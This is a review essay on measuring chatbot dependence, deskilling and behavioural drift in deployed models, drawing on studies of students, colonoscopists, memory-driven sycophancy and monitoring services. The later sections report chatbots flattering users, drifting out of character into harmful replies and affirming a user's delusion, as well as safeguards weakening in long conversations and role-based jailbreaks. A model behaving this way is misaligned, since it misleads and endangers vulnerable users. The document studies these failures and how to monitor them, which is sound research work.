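No single measure covers the need, the difficulty of cutting down and the cost.

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ask about craving, distress and loss of control, and repeat the same questions over months | Users who don't notice a problem or won't admit to it |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Ask whether the user has tried to use the chatbot less, and what happened | Anyone who has never tried |
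| Response to a pause | Have volunteers go without for a week, and record distress, early returns and switches to other chatbots | People too dependent to volunteer |
| Displaced sleep or company | Compare sleep records, diaries or time with friends before and during use | Whether the chatbot caused the change |
| Future preference | Offer a choice between a person and a chatbot for the next serious conversation | Whether the user could do without the chatbot |

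Several questionnaires already measure user dependence. Fang and colleagues used a nine-item scale of emotional dependence, the ADS-9, and a scale of problematic ChatGPT use, the PCUS, both scored from 1 to 5. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists others for compulsive use and unhealthy attachment, and cites recent work on how people may overestimate a chatbot's usefulness while misjudging their dependence on it. A general question such as "Are you addicted?" would be a particularly poor measure. Kirk and colleagues mention a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones.

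Questions about past attempts to cut down are easy to ask and closely match the definition of dependence, but the circumstances of an attempt matter. A translator who tries a week without the chatbot and gives up because she can't meet her deadlines shows practical reliance, whereas someone who opens it again at two in the morning after resolving to sleep shows trouble controlling his use.

A pause in use gives more direct evidence because the researcher can observe what happens. It should be long enough for the inconvenience to wear off, and the researcher should ask what people did with the time. If a man feels restless on Monday but is having dinner with his neighbour by Friday, the chatbot had probably been taking time from something he values more. Taking the chatbot away from someone in crisis could be dangerous, so a study would have to exclude such people or reduce their access gradually.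 Accidental pauses also happen, and users of companion apps have described grief after updates that changed their companion. This grief shows attachment, but it doesn't show that the companion was harming them, because people can also grieve for things that only did them good.

Losing sleep or time with other people counts as a harm of chatbot use only if the user values what was lost and would otherwise have had it. Insomniacs, for example, may chat at three in the morning because they are already awake. A diary from before the person started using the chatbot helps show what their habits were, but few people will have kept one.

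*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the last measure in the table. Participants talked with a human or an AI listener, then chose between a human stranger and an AI companion for a future talk about a significant emotional experience. According to the paper's title, AI support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it. A stranger is a weak alternative, so the result might be different if participants could choose a close friend.

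A company could also estimate dependence from phrases in conversations, without asking users anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such scores can be only weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly.

Because the measures capture different things, their results can differ enormously. Imagine a survey of 1,000 heavy users in which 300 say that they often crave the chatbot. Of those, 120 have tried to cut down and failed, and 50 of the 120 have lost sleep, friends or something else that they want back. A report based on craving alone would put dependence at 30%. Under the full definition it is 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

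### Is "dependence" a moral label?

A sceptic might say that people call heavy use "dependence" only when they dislike the thing being used, since few people would worry about a woman who plays the cello for six hours a day.

The definition would treat the musician the same way as a chatbot user, regardless of how many hours she plays or how respectable music is. She is dependent if she keeps playing on an injured wrist and wishes she could stop but can't, and not if she can take a month off when her wrist hurts.

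The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Giving people a higher score for calling a chatbot a friend assumes that such a friendship is unhealthy. The "dependency" group in the trial by Kirk and colleagues has a similar problem, because giving a slightly lower rating and feeling slightly sadder on a Friday could be enough to put someone in it. An isolated person with a disability may also need a chatbot badly and give up nothing for it. Her isolation is a serious problem, but calling her dependent would blame it on the chatbot, which is the one thing that helps.

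Public disapproval can also produce some of the symptoms of dependence. If newspapers keep calling chatbot use shameful, more users will try to stop, some will fail, and many will feel guilty. A questionnaire would then record more dependence even though nobody's use had changed, so guilt alone should not count as the harm. Researchers should look for something the user has lost and wants back, such as sleep or a friendship.

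A good measure of dependence should also give some heavy users low scores. If no one who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day scores low, the questionnaire is probably measuring only hours of use, which are easier to count directly.

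## Loss of independent judgement and how to measure it

A chatbot user can become worse at thinking for herself while keeping her friends, sleep and free evenings, and so showing no sign of dependence. Loss of independent judgement, as defined earlier, concerns what she can and will do without the chatbot. The basic test is therefore to give her a task before she starts using the chatbot and a similar task some months later, both without the chatbot's help.

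### One mistake and three losses

Four situations are easy to confuse. The examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer once | An accountant copies a wrong tax rate from a chatbot | Plant some wrong answers and count how many he accepts |
| Losing a skill through disuse | After two years of letting a chatbot check his accounts, he can't find errors that he used to find | Test him unaided before and after |
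| Never acquiring a skill | His trainee has always used the chatbot and never learned to find them | Compare her unaided work with that of trainees who learned without it |
| Ceasing to question one's own beliefs or choices | The owner of the firm no longer asks himself whether his plans could fail | Have him decide and give his reasons before he gets any advice |

Someone whose skills are intact can still accept a wrong answer from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI for diagnosis. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and even doctors trained in how AI works were misled. This is usually called automation bias. But people don't always defer to a machine. In a randomised trial from the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not score significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it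 (76% versus 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Presumably many of the doctors overruled the model when it was right, or never asked it the right question.

The other three can go unnoticed when the work is good. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of the accountant's questions correctly and he copies every answer. He will score 80% whether he still has the skill, has lost it or never had it. Similarly, an owner who blindly follows the chatbot's advice will do as well as one who thinks it through, as long as the advice is sound.

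A before-and-after test is not enough for the trainee because, like the pupil with the study coach, she can improve and still end up behind where she would otherwise have been.

### Two users with the same score

Anna and Ben both score 80% on their work with a chatbot, in January and again in April. Without it, both score 70% in January, but in April Anna scores 72% and Ben 58%. Their employer, who sees only their work with the chatbot, would consider them equally good in both months. But the chatbot adds 8 points to Anna's score in April and 22 to Ben's, and only the unaided test shows this.

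One test of one person is weak evidence, however. If each test has 50 questions, the difference between Ben's two results has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so a drop of 12 could easily be chance. With 300 questions per test, the standard error is about 4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A study of many users can use shorter tests because chance differences average out across users. The April questions should be new but equally hard, since Ben may remember the old ones.

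How the chatbot is taken away also matters. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group did all 15 without help. On the last three, people who had used GPT-5 did worse and were less persistent. The researchers had told everyone that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treated skipping a problem as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

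People don't forget fractions in the time it takes to do 12 problems. The group without help had just practised on 12 problems, which may explain part of the gap, and the other group may have been annoyed to lose a tool that made the work easy. The experiment measured the immediate effect of a single exposure. A second test the next day, announced in advance, would have shown whether people were still less willing or able to do the work.

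### School mathematics with and without hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to one of three conditions. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

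The conditions differed only in the practice part. One group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT whose prompt included the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but whose prompt also included the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

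| Condition | Practice, out of 100 | Unaided exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The exam estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3% to a loss of about 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and had no detectable effect on exam marks. Anyone who judged the two tools by practice marks would have concluded that both helped students learn.

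GPT Base might have harmed students' learning by giving them wrong answers or by saving them the effort of working the problems out. Bastani and colleagues partly separated these explanations. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", so the researchers asked GPT Base this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. Students did much worse in practice on the problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. This suggests that the harm came mainly from copying, and that a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented it.

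Students with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better when they hadn't. A questionnaire about how much people have learned, or how capable they feel, is therefore a poor replacement for an unaided test.

This experiment compared groups of students and did not track decline within each student, so it shows students failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. Students learned less from a session with GPT Base, but each exam came straight after practice, and nobody tested them again months later to see whether the gap closed once they revised for their finals.

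*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating the GPT Tutor result as proof that a restricted tutor improves learning, since the exam showed no gain. But it also describes a randomised experiment by Kestin and others in which undergraduate physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit, as its title indicates.

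*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, a language model for teaching, and approved the vast majority without changes. The researchers say that measuring longer-term learning would need a different approach. They also note that tutors might pick up good ideas from LearnLM and use them in sessions without it, which would make the difference between the two kinds of session look smaller than it is.

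These trials suggest that chatbots do not damage learning in general. The harm in Turkey came from a tool that gave out answers, and giving the same model different instructions removed most or all of that harm. But an ordinary chatbot is much closer to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor, and a student rushing to finish homework has little reason to ask for hints instead of answers.

### Colonoscopists after the arrival of AI

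In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres to find out whether experts lose a skill they already have. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

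The AI in this study was an image-recognition system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. The centres introduced it at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

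Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

In the same later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. If the researchers had compared only days with and without AI, AI would have appeared to raise detection by about 3 percentage points. Compared with the earlier baseline, the doctors seem to have become worse without AI, and AI seems to have made up only about half the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison group were already using it on other days.

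The study has several weaknesses, many of which the researchers list. All four centres adopted AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors who continued without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that this extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors and lowered the detection rate by itself. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly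 less dangerous growths.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. A missed adenoma harms the patient whether the cause was inattention or lost skill, but the cause affects what should happen next. Doctors may return to their old habits as soon as they know they are working without AI, but they would need practice to regain a lost skill.

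In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away altogether. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
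|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

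This is the best evidence against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't rule deskilling out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, and a fall of 5 points would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also been examining patients for well over a year by then, so they should have improved anyway, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might miss first.

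Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem of time with a three-year study by Okumura and others. In that study, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster.

Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", his term for evidence from one study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the nine studies he appraised, further weakens the case for a lasting loss. In reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

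### Beliefs and choices

We can check whether a doctor has missed an adenoma, because it is either there or not. It is much harder to test whether the woman who asks every night about her friend has stopped questioning her own side of the story, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

Research by Cheng and others is relevant to her case. As Anderson and colleagues summarise it, chatbots endorse questionable accounts of events far more often than people do, and sycophantic models reduce users' "prosocial intentions" (plans to do something for others, such as making up after a quarrel) and make users more dependent on the model.

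If a flattering chatbot makes a woman less willing to ring a friend after a quarrel, she may well have stopped asking what she did wrong. But her reluctance is only indirect evidence of that. She may have thought hard about the friendship and reasonably decided that it was over. Her reluctance may also fade by the next morning. To show a loss of judgement, researchers would have to find that the effect lasted, and preferably that it spread to quarrels she had never discussed with the chatbot.

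Longer trials can show whether an effect grows or wears off, as the appeal of a warm chatbot partly did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues mention a 2026 trial in which Ibrahim and others studied how three weeks of sycophantic conversations affected people's perceptions of their relationships. However, a sycophantic chatbot might distort those very perceptions. If a user rates a friendship lower after three weeks, the friendship may have deteriorated, or she may only have come to think less of it. Asking the friend too would help to tell these apart.

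Mitchell and colleagues warn that volunteers in such trials may use a chatbot differently from people at home because they know that researchers are recording their conversations. Someone who expects a stranger to read the transcript might describe a quarrel more fairly than she would in private, which would give the chatbot a less one-sided account to agree with.

Expressions of doubt can also mislead an observer. Anderson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a user caught up in an escalating story asked the chatbot for sanity checks, and the chatbot made these requests part of the story. A researcher who counted how often users express doubt would probably have scored this user as independent, even though the user was asking the source of the belief whether it was true. Relatives of other users said that the users came to treat ordinary supportive phrases as confirmation.

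To test the woman's unaided judgement, the researcher could describe a quarrel between two strangers and ask her who is in the right, how sure she is, what the other side would say and what would change her mind. Three months later she would get a different quarrel of similar difficulty. People who don't know whether she used a chatbot, or which one, would score her answers for how well she understood both sides. Becoming surer while giving weaker reasons would count against her, but a change of opinion would not, because she may have learned something.

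Some of her judgements can be checked against events. Suppose that in January she makes 20 predictions about people she knows, such as whether her sister will ring by Sunday, and is 90% sure of each. If 18 come true, her confidence is about right. If in April she is again 90% sure of each of 20 predictions and only 12 come true, she has become overconfident. These numbers are invented, and as with Ben's test, a researcher would want many more predictions or people. The test works only for predictions that turn out to be true or false, so it can't assess her judgement about whether she should forgive her friend.

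Whether someone takes a chatbot's advice is a poor measure of lost independent judgement. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots and were no better off for it, but a person who takes advice may have thought it over carefully. Someone who rejects everything a chatbot suggests may also be doing so out of stubbornness rather than good judgement.

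### When handing over a skill is sensible

People may not mind losing many of the skills they now hand over to chatbots, just as hardly anyone minds that few people can still shoe a horse. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can turn their attention to something else. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A colonoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might spend more time on reaching blind spots and deciding which growths matter. On this view, a fall in unaided performance is partly a trade-off for doing the whole job better.

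AI that makes a doctor worse at working without it can still raise her average detection rate if it is available often enough. Suppose she finds adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 36% with AI and 22% without it. If AI is available for a share *a* of examinations, her average is 36*a* + 22(1 − *a*), which is higher than 28 when *a* is more than 6/14, or about 43%. A clinic whose AI works nearly every day should therefore use it, even though its doctors have become worse without it. The actual Polish figures are less favourable, because the 25.3% with AI was below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

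An average can mislead when the tool fails at a bad moment. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without AI, and that patients might then be worse off than before AI was introduced. Aviation has had this problem for longer, and Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they can still fly safely when it fails.

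The loss also matters if the tool makes mistakes that a person has to catch. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors, leaving 3% of cases wrong. If the supervisor loses skill and catches only 40%, 6% of cases are wrong. Combined accuracy drops only from 97% to 94%, but twice as many people receive a wrong result. The supervisor needs this skill every day, even when the tool is working normally, unlike a pilot who takes over only in an emergency. Chatbots make the problem worse because their mistakes are hard to predict. For example, a model that passes medical exams may fail at a task that looks similar and no harder.

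Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This would use up some of the time the AI saves, and it protects experienced doctors better than trainees, who have no earlier skills to maintain. If a whole generation learns only with AI, eventually nobody may be able to supervise it.

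People also have to know what they are giving up for delegation to be sensible. The driver who follows a map application can tell when she has arrived at the wrong address. The Turkish students could not tell that they had learned less, so they did not knowingly trade the skill for easier practice. The woman with the nightly question is in a worse position than either. If she lets a chatbot decide whether to trust her friend and it is wrong, she may lose the one person who could have told her it was wrong.

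## How a deployed model's behaviour changes

The experiments on dependence and judgement mostly used a chatbot that stayed the same throughout, but in ordinary use a chatbot can change while someone is getting used to it. Behavioural drift is a change in how a deployed model responds, either within a long conversation or from one version or month to the next.

### Four sources of apparent drift

Suppose the woman who asks every night about her friend feels in March that the chatbot takes her side more than it did in January. There are four possible explanations, and each needs a different comparison to test it.

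| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation grew long | The fortieth reply flatters her more than the first | Send the same message in a new session |
| The chatbot remembers her | A new session starts with notes that her friend lets her down | Send the same message with memory on and off |
| The company updated the model, its instructions or a filter | Everyone gets more agreeable replies from Tuesday on | Send the same messages, without any history, before and after that day |
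| Different people are asking, or asking about different things | More users ask about quarrels | Compare replies to the same kind of question in both months |

A change in what users ask about can look like drift even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 2% of replies about coding and 12% of replies about relationships. If 80% of messages are about coding and 20% are about relationships, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. If the share about relationships grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. A company that looked only at the overall rate might withdraw an update that hadn't caused the increase.

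The woman's own impression is weak evidence too, because people's views of a chatbot change as they use it. In a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept nothing between sessions for one group, received summaries of earlier sessions for another, and received a profile from a survey for the rest. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed changed mainly with repeated use rather than personalisation, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

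### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many messages.

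After a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This figure depends on which conversations the company picks for the test.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a cause inside the model. Developers train a language model to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate or a prophet. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured how far a model has moved from its usual character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded roughly like this:

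1. They told each model to play 275 different characters and asked every character the same 240 questions.
2. They averaged the model's internal activations over each character's replies, and did the same for replies in its normal role.
3. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the normal role. The result is a list of numbers that they call the Assistant Axis.
4. They used these numbers as weights to turn the activations behind any later reply into a single score. A high score means that the model is close to its usual character.

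They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous score. If so, long emotional conversations pull a model out of character because of the messages they produce, not because of their length alone. But messages about grief differ from messages about code from the first turn,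 so some of the 53% to 77% may reflect the subject. Sending an identical message as the first turn and as the fifteenth would separate the two explanations.

One case study suggests that models can recover. Qwen, prompted to play a broker of inside information, answered a series of unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its score returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

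Models that left their usual character also tended to give more harmful answers. The researchers put the models into various roles with 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the score and the rate of harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value), so the score accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Because the experiment used instructions to change the models' character, it doesn't show that a model that drifts during a conversation about loneliness becomes equally dangerous.

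The case studies come closer to that situation. In one, a user who was becoming convinced of a theory about AI consciousness mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers replayed the conversation with activation capping, a method that keeps the score from falling below a set minimum. With capping, Qwen hedged and did not encourage the delusion. In a larger test, capping cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks.

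None of the three models was a frontier model, and most of the users were simulated, so nobody can use these results to estimate how often ChatGPT or Claude drifts. A company could still calculate such a score for its own chatbot during live conversations and treat a drop in it as a warning.

### Memory and agreement

Starting a new chat clears a long conversation, but memory may carry part of it over. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how a user's history affects a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

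The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human graders in 81.5% of a sample. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations.

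| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help to test this. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

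This is good evidence that memory can make a model more sycophantic, since the questions stayed the same and only the history changed. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't always have this effect. The researchers built their own memory profiles because they could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work better or worse. Two weeks is also short compared with the months of notes a chatbot might hold about the woman and her friend.

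*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The researchers gave 18 models invented memories about a user, followed by a question whose answer should not depend on them. On the questions about sycophancy, the median failure rate was 97%. However, the researchers had used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The result therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it is almost no help in estimating how often the weakness appears in ordinary use.

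Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 questions that a model can answer well only if it uses its memories. Without these, a model that ignored everything it knew about the user would look perfectly safe. *OP-Bench* (2026) also checks whether a model agrees that it remembers something the user never told it. If the woman writes "as you said last week, she was lying", a sycophantic chatbot may accept this even though it said no such thing.

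### Updates and fixed questions

Researchers can check whether an update changed a model by asking it the same questions before and after. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among other changes, they reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "yes" in March and always "no" in June would fall from 100% to 0% without having lost any skill. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, it would score 50% both times.

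Half of the questions in a test for sycophancy should come from users who are right. If the user is wrong in every question, a model that has started to contradict everyone will appear to have improved.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a service that makes such comparisons every two weeks. It prompts models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and records which requests they refuse. The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results.

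In the summer of 2025, AI Watchman confirmed a change that OpenAI had announced, finding that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. It also found unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%.

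These jumps involve few pages. Each topic had about ten, so the rise on Israel amounts to about four more refusals, and the rise on abortion came from two pages. With 52 categories, several models and a new round every fortnight, some jumps will also happen by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some of the pages another 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose refusals about abortion had also risen. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. But it also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds, so one request per page is clearly too few.

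Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased. They note that Texas was passing a law against abortion medication the same week, but say any connection is speculation.

Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, has since proposed such probing on a much larger scale. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose systems that question many chatbots every day or week, in many languages and on many devices, and save the answers. Their best argument is that these answers can't be collected later, so a researcher in 2028 can find out what ChatGPT told voters in 2026 only if someone asked it at the time and kept the answers.

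Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each question 15 to 25 times. Sending all of AI Watchman's pages 20 times would take 62,420 requests per model in each round. Metaxa and Engler name cost as the most immediate obstacle. They want AI companies to give researchers cheaper access, foundations and universities to share the systems, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits. Their proposal is about political information, but the same method would work for sycophancy.

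### An alarm for small, lasting changes

Suppose a developer sends a fixed set of questions to a chatbot every week and measures the share of sycophantic replies. The share is normally 5%, and a simple alarm goes off in any week when it exceeds 8%. This catches a sudden jump, but a rise to 6.5% could last for years without triggering the alarm.

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses from week to week:

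S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − slack)

Here x(t) is the percentage of sycophantic replies in week *t*, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at 0. The baseline is the normal rate, and the slack is a small allowance that keeps ordinary ups and downs from adding up. The total never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot hide a later problem.

Suppose the baseline is 5%, the slack is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 4. If the rate rises to 6.5%, S grows by 6.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 1 each week. It reaches 4 in the fourth week and 5 in the fifth, which sets off the alarm. The table gives the same calculation for other lasting changes.

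| New weekly rate | Added to S each week | Cumulative-sum alarm | One-week limit of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0 | never | never |
| 6.5% | 1 | week 5 | never |
| 7.5% | 2 | week 3 | never |
| 10% | 4.5 | week 1 | week 1 |

Real percentages vary by chance, so the developer needs enough replies. With 1,000 replies a week (50 questions, asked 20 times each), the weekly figure has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points, and false alarms would be very rare. With 200 replies, the standard error can be about 1.5 points, and the same settings could produce more than one false alarm a year. A larger slack or a higher alarm level would prevent this, but the developer would also take longer to detect a real change.

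The developer should not reset the baseline after every update. If the sycophancy rate starts at 5% and each weekly update raises it by 0.4 percentage points, resetting the baseline each time means the alarm never goes off, even though the rate reaches 9% after ten updates. With the baseline fixed at 5%, the alarm goes off in the sixth week.

When monitoring shows a rise in sycophantic replies, the grader may have changed rather than the deployed model. If the grader is a language model, an update to it can raise the count by itself. To check for this, the developer should keep the old replies and have the current grader score them again. If their scores have risen too, the problem is in the grading.

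Asking questions without any conversation history can reveal that a model was updated, but not whether it has become worse in long conversations or with memory. To test this, the developer could also ask each question at the end of a scripted forty-message conversation and, separately, with a memory profile added. If only the answers in long conversations get worse after an update, the developer can focus on how the model handles long conversations.

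### What outsiders cannot observe

Researchers outside the company usually test the model through a programming interface, which is not quite the same as the product the public uses. AI Watchman approximates ChatGPT by combining replies from OpenAI's models with results from OpenAI's separate moderation tool. ChatGPT itself adds its own instructions and possibly memories, and some users may get a version that OpenAI is still testing. Researchers could use the ordinary app, but a new test account would not have the woman's three months of conversations in its memory.

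Outsiders can show that a model's replies changed but cannot tell why. A rise in refusals might come from new training, a new line in the system prompt or a stricter filter, and only the company has the records to identify the cause. Outsiders also cannot calculate a score like the one from the Assistant Axis for a closed model, because they have no access to its activations.

Monitoring systems can also measure the wrong thing. AI Watchman finds refusals mainly by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model instead produced a passage calling the island an "inalienable part of China". The system did not count this as a refusal because the passage contained no refusal phrase. Phrase searches are even less suited to detecting sycophancy, which has fewer characteristic phrases.

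Even perfect probing would measure only the chatbot's behaviour. It might show that flattery rose by 1.5 points in May, but not whether anyone became more dependent on the chatbot as a result.

### Grief after updates

When a company corrects a chatbot that has become too flattering, as OpenAI did by withdrawing the GPT-4o update, users who have grown attached to it may feel the correction as a loss.

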